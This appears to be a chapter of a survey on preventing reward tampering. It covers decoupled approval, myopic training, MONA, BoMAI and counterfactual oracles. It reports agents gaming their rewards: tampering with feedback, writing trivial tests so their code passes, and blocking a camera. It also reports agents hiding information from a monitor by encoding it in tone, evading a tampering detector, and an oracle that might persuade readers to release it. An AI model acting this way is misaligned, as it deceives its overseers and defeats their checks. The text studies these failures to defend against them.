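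| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Ordinary approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Ordinary approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
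| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% rate measures how often an agent moves them by accident. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate and earned nearly as much reward. The Q-learning version stayed at 12%, perhaps because the correction works less well with neural networks than with tables.

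Much of the improvement over standard learning came from training agents only on immediate approval, which gave them no incentive to set up future chances to tamper. *MONA* later developed this approach. The ordinary approval agent collected apples until it came across a block, threw the block to raise its feedback, and went back to collecting apples. Decoupling removed most of this opportunistic tampering.

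The tampering detector, a neural network trained on labelled examples, missed none of the episodes with tampering when tested on a standard agent it hadn't seen before. The researchers then used it in training, penalizing suspected tampering and ending the episode immediately when the detector was more than 50% sure. The new agent learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time, and it tampered without triggering the cutoff in 46% of episodes. The detector's accuracy on the earlier agent was a poor guide to how well it would work against an agent that gained by evading it.

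In another task, the simulated overseer had learned to avoid tampering. With standard learning, the agent still tampered in 68% of episodes, while every approval agent tampered in between 1% and 3%, with or without decoupling. An overseer who recognizes tampering gives the agent a reason to avoid it, which decoupling alone does not do. The two measures work well together because decoupling can cover the kinds of tampering that the overseer misses.

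Uesato and colleagues also generated 1,000 small random worlds in which the corruption was larger than the rewards. Decoupled policy gradients reached at least 80% of the overseer's own return in all of them, while ordinary approval did so in 35%. These worlds satisfied the proof's assumption. The blocks in REALab probably didn't, so the results there suggest that the method can still work when the assumption doesn't fully hold.

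### What the guarantee requires

Some condition on the corruption is necessary, because if tampering replaced every rating with the same constant, the feedback would contain no information about the overseer's preferences and no algorithm could learn them. But Uesato and colleagues consider their condition too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the feedback specifically on queries about those same actions.

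People are easy to influence in this way. If a personal assistant persuades its user that addictive games are good for them, the user rates game recommendations more highly, but probably not much else. This is the case with the threshold of 0.1 in the example. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a weaker guarantee may hold as long as the agent rarely picks such actions, but they leave the proof to future work. Their results also don't settle whether an agent that learned not to tamper in training would behave the same way in new situations.

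The method also assumes that the overseer knows the environment well enough to give its highest rating at each step to the action that is best in the long run. In the experiments, the simulated overseer met this condition because it had learned from the true rewards. A human overseer has no such training. Decoupling also makes the job harder, because the overseer has to rate actions the agent didn't take by imagining results that nobody will observe.

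Feedback from people also takes time to collect, and the main experiments used roughly 100 million steps per agent. Uesato and colleagues point to related methods that learned simple games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback. They also suggest that people could rate larger actions, such as "go to the door", instead of each movement. Larger actions are more natural for people to judge, but each can set off a long series of smaller steps, any of which might involve tampering.

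Accurate approval is hard to get from the people who supervise current agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs doesn't reliably catch agents' errors, and that people need to supervise the work as it happens. Even close supervision may not be enough when the agent has information the supervisor lacks. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) describes a chief executive without technical training who supervises a coding agent. The agent proposes to rewrite the login system, then inspects the code and discovers that the change would expose a hidden bug and cause occasional login failures.

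The executive can't inspect the code and might well approve the change. Christiano's original agent would predict what the executive would say after coming to understand the situation, so it would drop the proposal. Decoupled approval learns from the rating the executive actually gives. If the executive approves, the method would train the agent to make the change, even though nobody has tampered with the rating.

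## Myopic training and MONA

In some tampering, the agent first covers a sensor or weakens a test and only later collects the extra reward. The first step usually earns nothing by itself, so an agent learns it only if training credits that step with some of the later reward. Myopic optimization removes this credit by training each action only on its own immediate reward. It accounted for much of the drop in tampering among the approval agents in REALab.

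### Dropping the later rewards

Myopic optimization amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0 in the sum that an ordinary reinforcement learner maximizes. *MONA* illustrates the effect with a small gridworld in which the agent is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. If it first blocks the camera with a box, it can get both boxes into the hole.

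Suppose the honest plan takes 5 steps and the plan that blocks the camera takes 15. The honest plan earns 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 and the other earns 2 − 0.15 = 1.85, so ordinary training without discounting favours blocking the camera. Under myopic training, the step that blocks the camera scores −0.01, the same as any other step that doesn't put a box in the hole.

But a step that brings a box closer to the hole also scores −0.01, so a purely myopic agent has no reason to do the task either, unless a box is one push from the hole. MONA therefore gets the needed foresight from an overseer. Designers must first make the agent myopic, and two earlier papers show that setting γ to 0 is not always enough.

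### Training loops that bring the incentive back

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that can improve their scores by changing their own future inputs. A news recommender, for example, can predict clicks more accurately if it drives away the users who are hard to predict. The incentive is present because the behaviour would raise the score. It is hidden if the learner wouldn't pick up the behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. A myopic recommender never gets credit for the change in its users, so the incentive normally stays hidden. Changing the training procedure can reveal it, even if the reward stays the same.

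Their simplest test with actions is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | +0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 0.5 more reward now and 1 less on the next move. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, while one that always defects averages −0.5. Cooperation here represents any investment in future reward, so a properly myopic agent should defect.

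Agents with γ = 0 and a simple learning algorithm defected almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains a group of agents side by side and regularly overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each agent still learned only from its immediate reward, but with large populations the agents often ended up cooperating.

The copying is an outer training loop, and it can select for behavior that the inner loop doesn't reward. An agent that tends to cooperate has probably just cooperated, so its reward is higher when the outer loop compares agents, and the outer loop copies it. Cooperation was more common with larger populations and more frequent copying. It also appeared with a different outer loop that maximized total reward over several moves.

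Q-learning showed a similar failure without an outer loop. With γ = 0 and 10% random exploration, the agent cooperated 80–90% of the time in 3 of 5 runs. It tends to repeat its actions, so it mostly experiences cooperating right after it has cooperated, which earns 0, and defecting right after it has defected, which earns −0.5. This can cancel the advantage of defecting in the agent's estimates. The uncorrected Q-learning agent with decoupled approval had much the same problem.

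Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which each article makes readers more interested in its topic and changes how likely they are to return. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also made the readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. The extra change appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that a learner has to be fairly capable to exploit the incentive.

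One remedy they tried was context swapping, which rotates the agents through copies of the environment so that the later benefit of one agent's action goes to whichever agent arrives next. This brought cooperation down to nearly its original level in most versions of the dilemma, but it didn't work in the news simulation.

Designers of a myopic agent therefore have to examine both the reward and everything that selects among agents. For example, a company that trained many myopic models and kept the one with the best results after a month would be running an outer loop manually.

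### A myopic agent in a sealed room

An agent can also be myopic over a whole episode instead of a single step. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents such an agent, BoMAI (boxed myopic artificial intelligence). It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types back a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn 0.

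BoMAI maximizes only the reward for the current episode. It can influence the outside world only through the operator, who cannot leave until that episode's rewards are final. Any power it seized outside would therefore come too late to increase those rewards. In the causal influence diagram, no path runs from BoMAI's actions through the outside world to the rewards it maximizes.

However, BoMAI has to learn where its rewards come from. The reward might be the number the operator types or the number stored in the computer's memory, and BoMAI's experience fits both explanations equally well as long as nobody has ever altered the memory. If BoMAI settled on the stored number, it could see a benefit in tricking the operator into starting something outside that later changes the memory. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a diagram with good properties does not guarantee good behaviour. The agent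 acts on its own model of the world, which may differ from the designers' diagram.

They solve this by changing the prior, the weight BoMAI gives each possible model before it has any data. A model can use unlimited memory to work out what happens between episodes, but each memory cell it uses to work out events during an episode multiplies its weight by a factor β between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, ten extra cells cut a model's weight by a factor of about a thousand. A model in which the outside world affects the current rewards has to track that world during the episode. This should take more memory than modeling only the room and treating the outside world as frozen until the door opens.

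The safety theorem depends on a formal version of this idea, the Space Requirements Assumption. Under this assumption, any sufficiently accurate model in which BoMAI could gain by influencing the outside world uses more memory than the true model. If the assumption holds, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with harmless models approaches 1 as β approaches 0. As initial evidence, Cohen and colleagues found that programs with above-median scores on a public reinforcement learning leaderboard used more memory in larger environments. This evidence is much too limited to show that the assumption holds for a model of a room and the world around it.

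The theorem also gives no date by which BoMAI will become harmless. For the period before that, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) offers only informal arguments. The paper also concedes that BoMAI is not practical. The proofs require the true environment to be among the models BoMAI considers, which makes the set of models far too large for any real computer. They also assume that nobody tampers with the computer, and the design needs a room that no information can leave during an episode.

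BoMAI would be capable if someone could build it. A human mentor chooses its actions in some episodes, with decreasing frequency, and BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. But it earns that reward by convincing the operator, so it has a reason to be correct only when the operator can tell right answers from wrong ones. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, because people could find the faulty answers and adjust the procedure. For example, a team of operators could ask in a later episode for the best argument against an earlier proposal. This works for answers that people can check safely, but an operator who believes a harmful answer can still take it outside the room.

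### Adding an overseer's foresight

BoMAI needs walls to keep the long-term effects of its actions out of its reward. MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, is meant for agents that act in the open. *MONA*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, appeared at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. In each state s, the agent learns to choose the action a that maximizes

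rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a).

The instantaneous reward rᴵ is what the environment gives for that step. The approval rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. In the box-pushing gridworld, suppose the overseer gives 0.1 to each step that brings a box closer to the hole and 0 to every other step. A useful push then scores 0.09, and blocking the camera still scores −0.01.

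It is enough that the overseer sees no benefit in pushing the box to a particular spot, even if they don't realize that it would block the camera there. *MONA* illustrates this with an agent that makes money by using a computer and discovers that it can send ransomware. The agent's developers scan all outgoing code. If they train an ordinary agent against the scanner, it may learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent gets no extra approval for compressing code unless the overseer thinks compression is useful, even if the overseer has never worried about compression.

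Both terms of the objective are in the log, so the objective doesn't refer to any latent state. The overseer's forecast replaces actual future outcomes. Developers can keep their usual learning algorithms. They run complete episodes, add the approval to the reward at each step, and train on each step as if it were a separate episode.

In exchange, the agent loses strategies that work for reasons the overseer doesn't see. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. A MONA agent would be unlikely to learn such a move. The agent could still outperform the overseer by working faster or on a larger scale, or by suggesting new ideas and explaining them. The researchers advised against using MONA on the systems that existed when they proposed it, because developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking.

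### What the theorem rules out

*MONA* divides reward hacking by the number of steps it needs. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward. Multi-step reward hacking needs at least two steps to get the high return. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from the environment that it could react to.

The paper's Theorem 3.1 applies the path criterion to a single action. An ordinary agent has an instrumental control incentive on every later state and reward, because there is a path

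action → next state → later states → later rewards,

and those later rewards are part of what it maximizes. For a MONA agent, they are not utility nodes of the current action, and they don't lead to any. The agent therefore has this incentive only on the immediate result of its action, the instantaneous reward and the approval.

The approval is still on that list, so the agent can gain by making a step look better than it is, but it has no reason to make a later step look good. *MONA* treats this as progress based on two judgements, that people can evaluate a single action more easily than a long plan and that a hack that fits into one action is usually less dangerous. Both seem plausible when the steps are small, but they are claims about people and tasks that the theorem doesn't establish.

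The theorem also doesn't rule out multi-step hacks. A step that prepares a hack might score well by itself, and the agent could then carry out the rest without having planned it. Looking further ahead can also reduce reward. In one small example from the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

### Three experiments

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the main comparison, both methods got the same feedback at each step and differed only in whether training passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

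In the test-writing experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The model's code earned reward for the share of its own tests that it passed, with a small penalty for length. The model was prompted to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems to have much left to learn.

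After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing one trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted, then submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent solved the same problem by calling the standard sorting function. Later the ordinary agent settled on tests that a constant answer could pass. It earned more reward than the MONA agent but did worse on a separate set of good tests.

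The loan experiment tested whether an agent would hide information from a monitor. The model first summarized a loan application, then decided whether to grant the loan after seeing only its own summary. A monitor penalized any hint of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers generated the applications so that the sign of the applicant's cash flow matched the correct decision 70% of the time, while nationality matched it 100% of the time. All Welsh applicants should get the loan and all English applicants should not. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was

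0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

The ordinary agent scored almost perfectly, with hardly any penalties from the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. When a Welsh teacher had an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, the agent wrote a reassuring summary. When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, it warned that she had very little disposable income. Switching nationalities in this way sharply reduced the ordinary agent's score but didn't affect the MONA agent's score of about 0.4.

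A mistake in one run suggests that the monitor didn't cause the agent to hide the information. The researchers reversed the sign of the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, but the ordinary agent still left it out and encoded it in the tone. The researchers think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ordinary training can produce a hidden code, but weaker evidence that monitoring causes one.

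The third setting was the gridworld with the camera, where the researchers calculated the approval from a policy that already did the task as intended. The myopic agent pushed one box into the hole, while agents with a long enough horizon learned to block the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent had to look more steps ahead to do the task reliably. Even with large errors, agents with some horizons did the task well without hacking.

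| Experiment | What the ordinary agent learned | What the MONA agent learned |
|---|---|---|
| Test-writing | Trivial tests and code that passes only those | Better tests and working code |
| Loan decisions | To signal nationality through tone | To decide without nationality, scoring about 0.4 |
| Blocked camera | To block the camera and push in both boxes | To push in one box |

A MONA agent might avoid hacking only because it never tries to hack. To check this, the researchers started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent starting from scratch. Since this agent had plenty of experience with the hack, the result supports the view that MONA prevents hacking by removing the incentive for it.

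All three settings are small, and the researchers designed them to make hacking easy to see. In another environment, which gave no clear result, two language-model agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to make the agents collude. The agents tried several ways of colluding, including coded opening bids, but ended up bidding competitively under both methods. The team had also tried more realistic tasks but found it hard to get any multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models. In a discussion of *MONA*, one of the researchers expected this to have become easier and invited others to run the tests.

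### Approval that depends on outcomes

An overseer could judge an action better by seeing what it leads to. To test this, the researchers changed how they approved the loan summaries. They had a frozen model, one that was no longer learning, make the loan decision from each summary, and used the result as the approval. This might seem safe, because the agent can't coordinate with a later version of itself.

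Hacking came back anyway. The frozen model already responded to the tone of a summary, so the agent learned to write warmly about Welsh applicants and sceptically about English ones. The approval now depended on the frozen model's decision, which created the path

summary → frozen model's decision → approval.

The ordinary agent in the main experiment started similarly, by exploiting how the untrained model read its summaries. It later developed a code that its own decision step could read better than a frozen model could.

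*MONA* lists six ways to produce approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer decides on the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| 1. Predicts whether the action would help the overseer finish the task their own way | The agent can't learn a plan that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| 2. Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The prediction may be wrong |
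| 3. Asks a better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market | The forecaster may foresee a high reward without revealing that it comes from a hack |
| 4. Finishes the task personally, in a simulator or for real, and uses the reward | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| 5. Has the agent finish the task in a realistic simulator | The incentives are close to those of ordinary training, except for hacks that need something the simulator lacks |
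| 6. Has the agent finish the task for real and assigns credit as ordinary training would | This is ordinary training |

The researchers expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments. A better forecast isn't always safer. With a prediction market in the loan task, for example, traders might notice the hidden signal in a summary and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would earn that reward.

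The ranking rests mostly on argument. The frozen-model test supports the warning about the fourth method, but the team did not test the whole range. The boundary may also be less strict in practice. One of the researchers suggested in the discussion of *MONA* that, for an agent that operates a computer, the overseer could probably see the screen that results from each action. That would prevent many simple mistakes while revealing only the immediate result.

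Two theorems in *MONA* show how much depends on the approval. If it equals the long-term value of each action under the best possible policy, the MONA agent also follows a best possible policy. If it equals the long-term value under an expert's policy, the agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. *MONA* presents these results as evidence that myopic agents can be competent. But both theorems define value by the environment's reward. If that reward counts boxes pushed in while the camera is blocked, the best policy is to block the camera, and approval that perfectly predicts the reward will teach the agent to block it. In the gridworld, the approval was safe because it came from a policy that did the intended task.

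### How much to put in one step

MONA assumes that designers can divide a task into steps that an overseer can judge separately. If the steps are too large, an agent can complete a whole hack within one. In the test-writing task, some MONA agents wrote code that listed the expected answer to each test. This takes only one step, so myopic training does not prevent it. The penalty for long code removed the incentive to do it.

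Smaller steps have the same drawback as in Christiano's design, because the overseer may not see where they are leading. The size of a safe step also depends on the agent. *MONA* says a step should be well below the size at which the agent could do something unacceptably dangerous, and nobody knows how small that is for a system far more capable than people.

A step that takes control of the overseer's judgement would be particularly dangerous. Suppose an agent writes a message so persuasive that the overseer gives it the highest approval and then trusts everything the agent does next, which makes later approvals unreliable. The agent gains nothing from the later trust, but the immediate approval is enough incentive to write the message. MONA therefore depends on other methods, such as giving the overseer AI assistance, to ensure that the overseer can withstand each single step.

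Designers can also let the agent look a few steps ahead, by having it maximize its rewards over a fixed number of steps together with the overseer's approval of the state it reaches. Rewards beyond the limit have no direct weight, whereas discounting only shrinks them. In the gridworld, a longer horizon made the agent better at the task but also more likely to block the camera. The researchers then changed the gridworld so that blocking the camera took up to three boxes. The agent could safely look further ahead when the hack needed more boxes. In a real task, designers wouldn't know how many steps the easiest hack takes.

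### Learning the approval

The approval in the gridworld came from a policy that already did the task perfectly, which designers won't have for a task they need to train an agent to do. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced this approval with a learned estimate. One classifier predicted from a state and an action whether the episode would end in the intended behaviour, and another predicted whether it would end in hacking. The approval was the difference between the two predictions.

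| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | Data released with *MONA* |
| MONA with accurate approval | 0% | 99.9% | Data released with *MONA* |
| MONA with learned approval | 0% | 11.9% | Heath's best pilot run |

The agent with learned approval never hacked, but it failed at the task about 88% of the time. It trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it may not have learned enough to hack or to do the task. Heath makes the same point and leaves open whether longer training would produce a competent agent or bring the hacking back.

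The classifiers also needed correctly labeled examples of hacking. Learning approval this way gives up one of MONA's main attractions, which is that the overseer doesn't have to recognize a hack. A model that learned from overseers' forecasts would keep this advantage, but the pilot didn't test one.

### Ngo's case against myopic training

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that the benefits of myopic training don't justify its costs. Part of the argument is mathematical. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in state s. Ordinary training leads to the same best policy if the reward is

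r = M(s, a) − γ × (highest approval available in the next state).

For example, suppose γ is 0.9, an action has an approval of 5, and the best action after it has an approval of 4. The equivalent reward is 5 − 0.9 × 4 = 1.4. An ordinary agent then values the action at 1.4 + 0.9 × 4 = 5, which is its approval. Every myopic agent therefore has a corresponding ordinary agent with the same best policy.

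Myopic training therefore doesn't require short-sighted reasoning. If the approval accurately reflects long-term consequences, an agent may have to think about those consequences to predict the approval. Ngo also doubted that myopic training would do much to prevent tampering. Serious tampering is hard to do by accident, so an agent that does it probably intends to, and designers need to stop that intention from forming.

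Myopic training makes the supervisor's job harder. If an agent sends an email, an ordinary supervisor can wait for the reply before giving any reward, since training will credit the later reward to the email. A myopic supervisor has to judge the email straight away, because waiting for the reply would again give the agent a reason to manipulate what happens in between. Even without waiting, a supervisor who wants a capable agent has to approve steps that lead to valuable results, and gaining power or resources is often such a step.

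Defenders of myopic training accept that it does not necessarily produce short-sighted reasoning. Their main reply is Christiano's point that mistakes in approval tend to do less damage than mistakes in a goal, because a disastrous plan would succeed only if the overseer made mistakes at many steps. In one boat-racing game, for example, an agent learned to go in circles because that earned more points than racing. A person rating each move would have disapproved of the circling.

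This reply also explains why the mathematical equivalence matters less than it seems. Designers can calculate the equivalent reward only after they have the approval, and the rewards they write directly are usually quite different. The reply is weaker when the overseer's mistakes are correlated. For example, an overseer who wrongly believes a plan is safe may approve every step.

The frozen-model experiment confirms Ngo's warning that approval based on outcomes brings multi-step hacking back, while the main experiments show that less informed approval can avoid it. The experiments don't show what a more capable agent would do if it reasoned about the long term anyway. *MONA* discusses this possibility and credits Ngo's criticism for it. Such an agent might take a single action that commits its later versions to its own plan. Myopic training wouldn't reward it for doing so, but might still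 favour the kind of agent that would.

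## Counterfactual oracles

The overseer of a MONA agent has to judge each action without waiting for its results, because approval that depends on results can bring back multi-step reward hacking. But for some questions, such as how much profit a company will make next year, only the result shows whether an answer was right. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed an oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions, that learns from real results without gaining anything by influencing them. People read most of its answers, but it gets reward only for answers that nobody reads.

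### Self-fulfilling predictions

An oracle can still affect the world through its readers. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, give the example of a system that predicts share prices and gets reward for accuracy. It might predict that a company's shares will be worth nothing in a week. If people trust the system enough, the prediction itself could bankrupt the company, and the system would get full reward. The reward function and its inputs are all working correctly, but there is a path

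answer → readers' reactions → outcome → reward,

so the oracle can gain by choosing an answer that makes itself true.

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume, more pessimistically, that at least one possible answer would persuade the readers to release the oracle from its computer, and that release would give it the maximum reward. An oracle rewarded in the ordinary way would choose that answer.

### The erasure event

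Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

1. The oracle receives a question about some quantity F, such as a company's profit, and gives an answer o.
2. With a small probability, the system hides the answer from everyone. This is an erasure event, E.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and the system shuts it down. Only then do people read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome, records it from a source chosen in advance, and scores the answer.

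The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 in an erasure event and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting the value it really expects. One such rule is the negative squared error, −(F − o)².

The expected reward is the probability of an erasure times the expected score in an erasure. The oracle cannot change that probability, so it maximizes the expected score, which is

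E[−(F − o)² | E] = −Var(F | E) − (E[F | E] − o)².

Nobody reads the answer in an erasure event, so o affects neither the variance of F nor its expected value. The oracle can reduce only the last term, which it does by answering o = E[F | E], the value it expects if nobody reads the answer. Suppose the profit in that case is equally likely to be 4 or 8. Answering 6 gives an expected score of −4, while answering 7 gives −5.

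The oracle gains nothing from an answer that would persuade people to release it, because its reward is already fixed at 0 if people read the answer, and nobody reads the answer if the system erases it.

Everitt and colleagues (2019) draw this as a twin network, a diagram with two copies of the world. People read the answer in one copy, and the reward depends on the other, so no path runs from the answer through the world to the reward. The objective also doesn't refer to any latent state, because the log contains the answer, the recorded outcome, and whether an erasure occurred.

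After a single erasure, the oracle can be scored on many questions by adding up the scores for each. The oracle can also name the most likely of several outcomes and give its probability. Under a suitable scoring rule, naming an outcome and correctly giving its probability p yields an average score of p², so if three outcomes have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the oracle scores highest by naming the 50% outcome.

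### The profit example

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies whose profits, if nobody reads the forecast, run from 25 down to 0. Publishing a forecast changes the profit to

0.7 × (profit if nobody reads) + 0.6 × (predicted profit).

Suppose a company would make 6 if nobody read the forecast, and 4.2 + 0.6x if a forecast of x were published. The counterfactual oracle answers 6, and the real profit after publication is 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. An oracle scored on published forecasts would look for a prediction that comes true after people read it, which is 10.5, the solution to x = 4.2 + 0.6x.

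| How the oracle gets its score | Prediction | Profit if nobody reads | Profit after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| On erased answers only | 6 | 6 | 7.8 |
| On published answers | 10.5 | 6 | 10.5 |

An oracle can reach a prediction of 10.5 without any plan to manipulate investors. If it first predicts 6 and its developers keep retraining it on the latest result, its predictions rise to 7.8, 8.88 and 9.53, and continue towards 10.5.

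The experiment used a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units, which learned only from erasure events. Its squared error fell to zero on erased answers but not on published ones, because a perfect counterfactual forecast is too low by 30% of the unread profit. This leaves a mean squared error of about 19 if every company comes up equally often. The network only had to learn 26 numbers, so the experiment illustrates the definition but is weak evidence of how a more capable oracle would behave.

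### Erasures as training episodes

Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, explains that the design is a form of supervised learning in which an erasure selects the current episode for training. In supervised learning, a system learns from examples that come with correct answers, called labels. The label for what a photograph shows doesn't depend on the system's answer, but the label for a share price prediction can, because traders may act on the prediction before the price is known. The counterfactual oracle makes the label independent again by hiding the answer until the outcome is known.

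Developers could also get independent labels by training on old data and then leaving the system unchanged, but the patterns in old data may no longer hold as the world changes. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano recommends choosing training episodes at random after the system has answered. If the system can't predict the choice, it can't behave differently in training episodes, so good behaviour in training implies good behaviour in use. This guarantee covers what the oracle sees and writes but not what happens after people read the answer, so the real profit can still be 7.8.

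The drawback is that the oracle rarely gets feedback. If the system erases 1% of answers, people can use 99 of every 100, but the oracle learns from only one. Erasing answers more often speeds up learning but leaves people with fewer answers to use. Learning is slower still for questions about the distant future, because the oracle has to wait for the outcome to get its score.

Commenters on the forum post *problems with counterfactual oracles* worry that an oracle that learns this slowly would at first answer almost at random, and might produce a harmful message by chance. Others reply that the chance is negligible as long as nothing pushes the oracle towards such messages. Another problem is that answers people read get a reward of 0, which is also the score of a perfect forecast under the squared-error rule, so an oracle that treats these zeros as feedback could wrongly learn that those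 answers were perfect. One suggested remedy is to skip the update in those episodes. Developers could also train the oracle on past data first and use erasures only to keep it up to date.

### A secure scorer and a real erasure

The argument for the design assumes that the oracle can't influence the scorer. In the discussion of Wei Dai's post, the researcher Alex Turner objected that the scorer is a physical system and making it hard to hack is the same problem as building a secure box. Wei Dai replied that a program comparing two stored numbers gives the oracle much less to attack than a human reader does. That seems right, but it only makes tampering harder, and Wei Dai later became less confident. Like BoMAI, the oracle could learn to aim for the stored score instead of real accuracy.

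The scorer also needs a trustworthy source for the outcome. The oracle predicts the recorded value, so if a company falsifies its accounts, the highest-scoring answer is the false figure. Wei Dai describes a more serious case in which the oracle predicts that a hostile government or another AI system will take control of its training signal. The oracle might then give answers that benefit the future controller and harm its present users.

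The erasures also have to be unpredictable. If the oracle could predict when people would read its answer, it would have no incentive to be accurate in those cases, because its reward would be 0 whatever it wrote.

Even when nobody reads the erased answer, people may read another one. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. Suppose Oracle A and Oracle B both make forecasts for the company that would earn 6, and whenever the system erases one forecast, investors read the other. Each oracle then learns from profits that the other has influenced:

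A = 4.2 + 0.6 × B and B = 4.2 + 0.6 × A.

The only solution is 10.5 for both oracles. Their predictions are self-fulfilling again, even though each oracle is scored only when nobody reads its own answer. A commenter on Wei Dai's post points out that this could happen if several groups independently built oracles for the same market. They could prevent it by sharing a random number generator so that all the answers are erased together, but competitors would have to know about each other and agree to do this.

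Finally, the oracle must optimize only its score on the current question. Otherwise it could use the answers people read to influence them and make later questions easier. Scoring each question separately does not always prevent this, as seen in myopic agents trained with population-based training. In the discussion of Wei Dai's post, however, Christiano said that most common algorithms do optimize performance within an episode.

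### The world in which nobody reads the answer

The oracle describes what happens after an erasure, so people have to arrange for something informative to happen then. If they ask whether a medical treatment will work, they learn something only if they would test the treatment after an erasure. In an example from *Contest*, Armstrong's competition for good questions, people commit to choosing two research teams at random after an erasure, funding both for a year and comparing the results. They then ask the oracle which team would most consistently outperform the others. The winning entries mostly asked what people would have produced if they had done some difficult work themselves, which commits people to doing that work whenever there is an erasure.

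For some questions, people want to know what would happen if nobody read the oracle's answer. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, observes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that they can then keep from coming true. If the oracle predicts a flood that will cause great damage, its readers can build a barrier.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the assumption "nobody reads this" is false as soon as someone reads the answer. When the outcome depends on what people believe, the answer then describes a situation its readers are not in. In the profit example, a manager who plans for a profit of 6 will be wrong by 1.8. This limits the oracle's usefulness but not its safety, and a manager who knew how investors usually react could correct for it.

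### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but limits the oracle to a short list of answers that the designers consider safe, such as "yes" and "no" or the names of some companies. The oracle gets its reward after people have acted on its answer, so they can ask for things they can recognize but not define, which an automatic scorer couldn't handle.

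This oracle can still make self-fulfilling predictions. If it is asked which share will rise most next week, investors may buy whichever one it names and push up its price. It works best on questions whose best answer stays the same after people hear it.

Several low-bandwidth oracles can also be dangerous together. Suppose the designers trust any message of 5 bits, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and needs 10 bits. They could ask two oracles for 5 bits each. If they can't score either half until they have both, each oracle could supply half of a harmful message and gain from the result.

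### The counterfactual reward function

Designers can use the same idea to protect a reward function that people keep correcting. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that predicts what its reward function would have become if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. It uses this hypothetical function to score the actual future. The agent's actions can't change the hypothetical function, because the safe policy is the same whatever the agent does.

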